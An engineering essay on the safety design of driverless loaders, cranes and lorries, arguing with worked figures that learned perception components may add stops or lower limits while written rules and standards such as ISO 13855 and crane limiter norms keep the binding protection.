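Interlocks prevent a movement until the machine is ready for it. If stabilisers or a boom must be in a particular position for safe travel, the Regulation generally requires that the machine cannot travel until they are in that position. On lifting machinery, the load must not fall or creep dangerously when the power fails, so designers fit valves that trap the oil in the cylinder. Neither function requires the machine to classify a scene. Starting is harder, because the operator must be able to check that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the machine from starting while someone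 is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get away. A driverless machine can combine locked gates, a warning and a delay, and a learned detector may extend the delay.

### Limits on speed, position and load

Speed limit and site boundary checks compare a measurement with a stored value. A stored boundary can be wrong, as it was when a driverless drill entered an occupied area in Western Australia. A neural network would not have provided the correct boundary either, though it might have detected a person or another machine ahead. A learned component may therefore shrink the permitted area, for instance when a camera shows that part of a haul road has collapsed. A person who has looked at the road should decide whether to enlarge the area again.

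The same method works in three dimensions. Where relevant, tall mobile machines must have protection against touching live overhead power lines. A written rule can lower the permitted boom height within a marked strip on either side of the line. A thin cable is hard for a camera to detect against a grey sky, but the line's position is already on the map.

For cranes and other lifting machines, the basic quantity is the load moment

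M = m·g·r

where m is the mass of the load, g is 9.81 m/s² and r is the horizontal distance from the machine. The European Union requires devices that warn the driver and prevent dangerous movements on lifting machines with a maximum load of at least 1,000 kg or an overturning moment of at least 40,000 Nm. A tonne held about four metres out produces that moment. On a crane without a driver, the warning protects nobody, so the limiter has to prevent the movement.

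The limiter uses a table of permitted loads for each configuration. If the table allows 8 tonnes at 6 metres and 5 tonnes at 9 metres, a crane with 6 tonnes on the hook may extend to 8 metres, provided the limiter interpolates linearly. CEN's *Cranes safety* (2023), the draft of a related standard, has separate clauses for limiters of capacity, motion and performance, which suits a design with one written limit for each hazard.

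The table is valid only for the crane setup on which it is based. CEN's 2013 draft introduced monitoring of the outriggers, the extendable legs that support a crane, because an operator may enter the wrong configuration. According to the crane manufacturer Liebherr, the 2014 amendment required this monitoring only to provide a warning. A driverless crane needs the measured outrigger width as a direct input to its limiter.

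Much of the argument about crane limiters has been over who may override them. Crane Briefing's *EN 13000 and the rated capacity limiter* reports that the manufacturers' federation FEM proposed replacing a key that overrode every cut-off with a button for setting up and dismantling the crane. Under the 2010 edition, the override key had to be outside the cab, the crane moved more slowly while the key was active, and a data logger recorded its use. KHL's *EN 13000:2010 amendment* (2010) adds that a button in the cab could release some extra capacity at reduced speed, to resolve deadlocks in which the limiter blocks further work. A neural network that could raise the limit would add another override, inside the control system itself. A driverless crane can resolve most deadlocks with a written rule that still permits movements that reduce the load moment.

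Wheel-slip control is less clear-cut. It compares the speed v of the machine with the speed w at the rim of each wheel:

slip = (v − w)/v

If the loader moves at 20 km/h while a braked wheel turns at only 15 km/h, the slip is 25%. A written rule can release the brake on that wheel when slip rises above, say, 20% and apply it again when slip falls below that. The rule doesn't require a measurement of how slippery the ground is, because it responds to the wheel's slip. But the best threshold varies with the ground. On loose gravel, a nearly locked wheel can push up a wedge of stones that helps it stop, while on wet rock it slides.

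A learned component could help here by choosing the threshold to suit the surface. A reasonable compromise is to let it choose a value between 10% and 30% if engineers have tested the machine at both ends of that range on every surface in its operating domain, so that its worst choice is one they have already tried. The learned controller on Lorentz and colleagues' acrobatic loader handled wheel speeds that the conventional one could not, which suggests that giving learned components more authority may eventually be worthwhile.

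### Learned estimates that feed a fixed limit

The hardest cases combine a learned estimate with a written limit. The stopping rule needs a deceleration value, which depends on grip, and the crane's limiter needs the weight of the load. If a network estimates these values, the comparison is still rule-based, but the protection depends on how accurate the estimates are.

A manufacturer could assume wet ground by default and let a camera network raise the speed limit whenever it classifies the surface as dry. With 10 metres clear ahead, the permitted speed would then rise from 17 to 23 km/h. If the network misclassifies wet ground as dry, the loader approaches at 23 km/h, brakes at 1.5 m/s² and hits an obstacle 10 metres away at about 16 km/h.

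If the ground is wet for a tenth of the working time, someone gets in the way once every ten hours, and the network misjudges wet ground once in 100 times, dangerous failures occur at a rate of

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴ per hour

This failure rate is too high even for PL a. To get below 10⁻⁶, the upper limit for PL d, the network could misjudge wet ground at most once in 10,000 times, even if nothing else in the chain ever failed.

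The danger disappears if the network can only lower the assumed deceleration:

a = min(a for wet ground, a estimated by the network)

The network's estimate can then slow the loader further on mud or ice. If the network is wrong, the loader drives either slower than necessary or at the speed it would have driven without the network. The default value must be safe across the operating domain without the estimate. If the quarry operates in frost, the default must be lower, because wet ground is not the worst case.

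This gives up some speed on dry days, but the manufacturer can recover part of it by testing the loader's braking. At the start of each lap, the loader could brake briefly on an empty stretch and record its deceleration. A written rule would raise the limit for the next ten minutes if the brakes achieved 3 m/s² and the rain gauge stayed dry. The test would also detect hot or worn brakes, which a camera cannot see. It would miss a wet patch further along the route, so the higher limit should apply only on stretches with the same surface and drainage.

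An assumption that is cautious for one function can also be unsafe for another. The obstacle stop should assume poor grip, because the loader then needs more room to stop. Tip-over protection may need to assume good grip, because a loader with a raised bucket can pitch forward if its tyres grip well enough for it to brake hard. A single learned grip estimate with a margin in one direction therefore cannot serve both functions, and each needs its own bound.

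Load estimates follow the same pattern, except that the cautious value is the higher one. In the crane example, if the estimate is 10% too low, the 6-tonne load is recorded as 5.4 tonnes and the limiter lets the boom extend to 8.6 metres, where the true load is 11% over the limit. The crane's structure would probably survive, because a powered lifting machine generally has to withstand a static test with 1.25 times its maximum load. But the test does not prove that a crane on soft ground stays upright. The limiter should therefore use the higher of the learned estimate and the weight calculated from cylinder pressure and boom geometry.

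Learned load estimates are still more likely to become acceptable than learned grip estimates. Formal verification is feasible for a small network with a few numerical inputs, such as pressure, boom angle, boom length and oil temperature. If measurements on the real crane also bound its error across the whole working range, the network could replace the conventional calculation.

Updating the estimator can change the limit, just as editing the rule can. The Machinery Regulation requires control systems to log the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale and to keep each record for five years after the upload. A manufacturer whose limit relies on a learned estimate should include the network's parameters in that log, since they are part of the safety software.

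### Distance sensors and person detectors

Engineers use ISO 13855 to calculate how far ahead a distance sensor must look. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) applies the October 2025 German edition to cameras and scanners that monitor a volume, for which the standard gives no specific instructions. The basic formula for someone approaching a dangerous machine is

S = K·T + D + Z

K is the person's speed, which DGUV sets at 1.6 metres per second for walking, and T is the time until the machine stops. D is how far someone can reach into the zone before the sensor detects them, and Z is the sum of the supplements for measurement errors and similar effects.

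DGUV works through an example with a robot that stops within 0.3 seconds. If the sensor reliably detects objects 55 millimetres across, the separation distance is 973 millimetres. If it detects only objects of 70 millimetres or more, the distance rises to 1,450 millimetres, because the sensor may miss an outstretched arm. If it detects only objects of 200 millimetres or more, the distance is 1,580 millimetres. A small loss of sensitivity can therefore add almost half a metre to the separation distance, and the engineer can calculate this increase before anyone installs the sensor.

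On a moving machine, Z also includes supplements for low ground clearance and for brakes that lose force. If hot brakes on the loader lose a fifth of their force, the braking part of its stopping distance grows by a quarter, from 5.1 to 6.4 metres. The standard also limits how high above the ground the zone may begin. For a device that only has to detect a whole body, the limit is 200 millimetres, or 300 if the risk assessment shows that this is sufficient. A scanner mounted 300 millimetres above the quarry floor would need that justification.

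A learned person detector does not fit easily into this calculation because the formula requires the size of the smallest object the sensor reliably detects, and a network has no such size. It may detect a hand at 20 metres but miss a whole person in a grey raincoat at five. The manufacturer can measure a distance at which the network detected every test person, but that result covers only the postures and clothing tested. It is therefore easier to justify adding the network to a measured stop than using it to supply a value in the formula.

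### Adding a stop and cancelling one

Suppose the quarry loader has a laser scanner with a fixed stopping rule and a camera network that detects people. The network may trigger additional stops or lower the speed, but it must not cancel a stop that the scanner triggers.

To see what the restriction achieves, assume that the scanner misses one person in 100, mostly people lying or crouching. The network misses one person in 50 overall, but one in ten of those the scanner misses, because unusual postures are difficult for both. Someone gets in the loader's way once every ten hours. In an eight-hour shift, the scanner stops the loader 40 times for weeds, boulders and dust. The network would correctly identify 36 of these stops as false, but in the same shift it also falsely detects a person five times when the scanner detects nothing. Each false stop wastes 20 seconds.

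| Arrangement | Share of people missed | Failed stops | False stops per shift | Time lost per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner alone | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 40 | 13 minutes |
| Network may add stops | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 45 | 15 minutes |
| Network may add and cancel stops | 1 in 50 | 1 in 500 hours | 9 | 3 minutes |

Compared with the scanner alone, the network makes the loader ten times safer if it can only add stops, but half as safe if it can also cancel them. In the second case, the loader brakes whenever the network reports a person and drives on whenever it does not, regardless of what the scanner detects.

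The restriction also limits the damage from errors nobody has measured. If a faulty update stops the network from detecting people in orange, or the network freezes on an old image of an empty road, the loader still has the scanner's protection. The manufacturer can then retrain the network without reducing protection below what the scanner provides, as long as the performance level depends only on the scanner.

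An added stop can do harm, so the network's commands should pass through the same tip-over limits as any others. Slowing down is often better than stopping. If the network detects someone 30 metres away and the loader slows to 10 km/h, its stopping distance on dry ground falls from 7.9 to 2.7 metres before the person comes near the scanner's zone.

The loader in the example loses 12 minutes per shift, or 2.5% of the working time, compared with one whose network may cancel stops. The lost time depends heavily on the restart rule. If a person had to walk over and release the loader after every stop, at five minutes each time, 45 stops would take up 3 hours and 45 minutes, and the operator would probably not accept the machine. If the loader may restart by itself once the zone has been clear for a few seconds, the lost time stays small. Automatic restart is acceptable where the zone also covers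 the places from which someone could climb aboard, or where the ladder has its own switch.

DGUV warns that false stops also tempt people to tamper with a detection zone. In studies by the insurers' engineers, some people kept extra distance from the zone, while others accepted triggering it as long as productivity did not suffer much. A quarry manager who loses output because weeds trigger stops may ask a mechanic to shorten the scanner's range, which would make the loader less safe than either calculation suggests.

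The manufacturer can reduce false stops without letting the network cancel any, for example by dividing the space ahead of the loader into two zones. In the outer zone, a scanner detection only triggers a precautionary slowdown, which the network may override if it classifies the object as a boulder. In the inner zone, a detection always stops the loader. The inner zone must be at least as long as the stopping distance at the current speed, plus an allowance for a person's own movement. Then, if the network wrongly overrides the slowdown for a person in the outer zone, the loader arrives faster but still stops in time, provided the scanner detects the person. The learned route planner can also reduce false stops by keeping the loader away from bushes and slowing it before a bend where the scanner would otherwise detect the bank.

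At the rock face, a written rule, not the network, should mute the scanner's stop. The rule could require the loader to be inside the mapped digging area with its bucket low, moving at no more than 3 km/h, a speed at which it stops within about half a metre. While the stop is muted, the network is the only automatic protection, so the operator still has to keep people on foot out of the digging area or give them transponders.

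The asymmetry is a default that evidence could change. If a manufacturer showed that the network alone detects people as reliably as the required performance level demands, including people who crouch or lie down, the argument against letting it cancel stops would no longer hold. Weaker forms of cancelling, such as delaying a stop, need the same evidence. If a rule waits one second after the scanner detects a person to check whether the network also detects one, a loader at 20 km/h travels 5.6 metres during the wait.

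### Fallback manoeuvres, routes and digging

A driverless lorry may have to choose between stopping on the hard shoulder, at the next exit or in its own lane, because braking on the spot is not always safe. It may need learned perception to assess each option, for example to judge whether the shoulder is free, but not to rank them. Engineers can write a rule that the lorry stops on the shoulder if two independent sensors report it clear for 250 metres, otherwise continues slowly to the next exit if its steering and brakes are sound, and otherwise brakes in its lane with its warning lights on. The people who rank the options decide which road users bear which risk, so others should be able to read and dispute the ranking.

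In an alternative based on Mehmood and colleagues' results, an unproven controller generates the manoeuvre and a trustworthy check accepts or rejects it. This would suit a lorry that has to steer between other vehicles, where a short list of prepared manoeuvres may contain nothing suitable. The lorry would still need a written last resort for when the check rejects every proposal.

Route planning and digging are the clearest cases for learning. Engineers struggle to describe how a bucket should move through blasted rock, and a poor dig normally causes delay rather than injury. DGUV's 2026 guidance would still require PL d for a learned path planner. That requirement is hard to justify for a loader with a separate stop function that has its own sensors and can handle the planner's worst driving. It is more reasonable for a machine whose protection depends on sensible driving, such as one whose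 brakes overheat after too many hard stops.

A manufacturer can check that assumption with a rule-based counter of protective stops. If the loader normally makes 45 in a shift and makes 90 after an update, either the site or the controller has changed. The counter could limit the loader to walking pace until someone finds out which.
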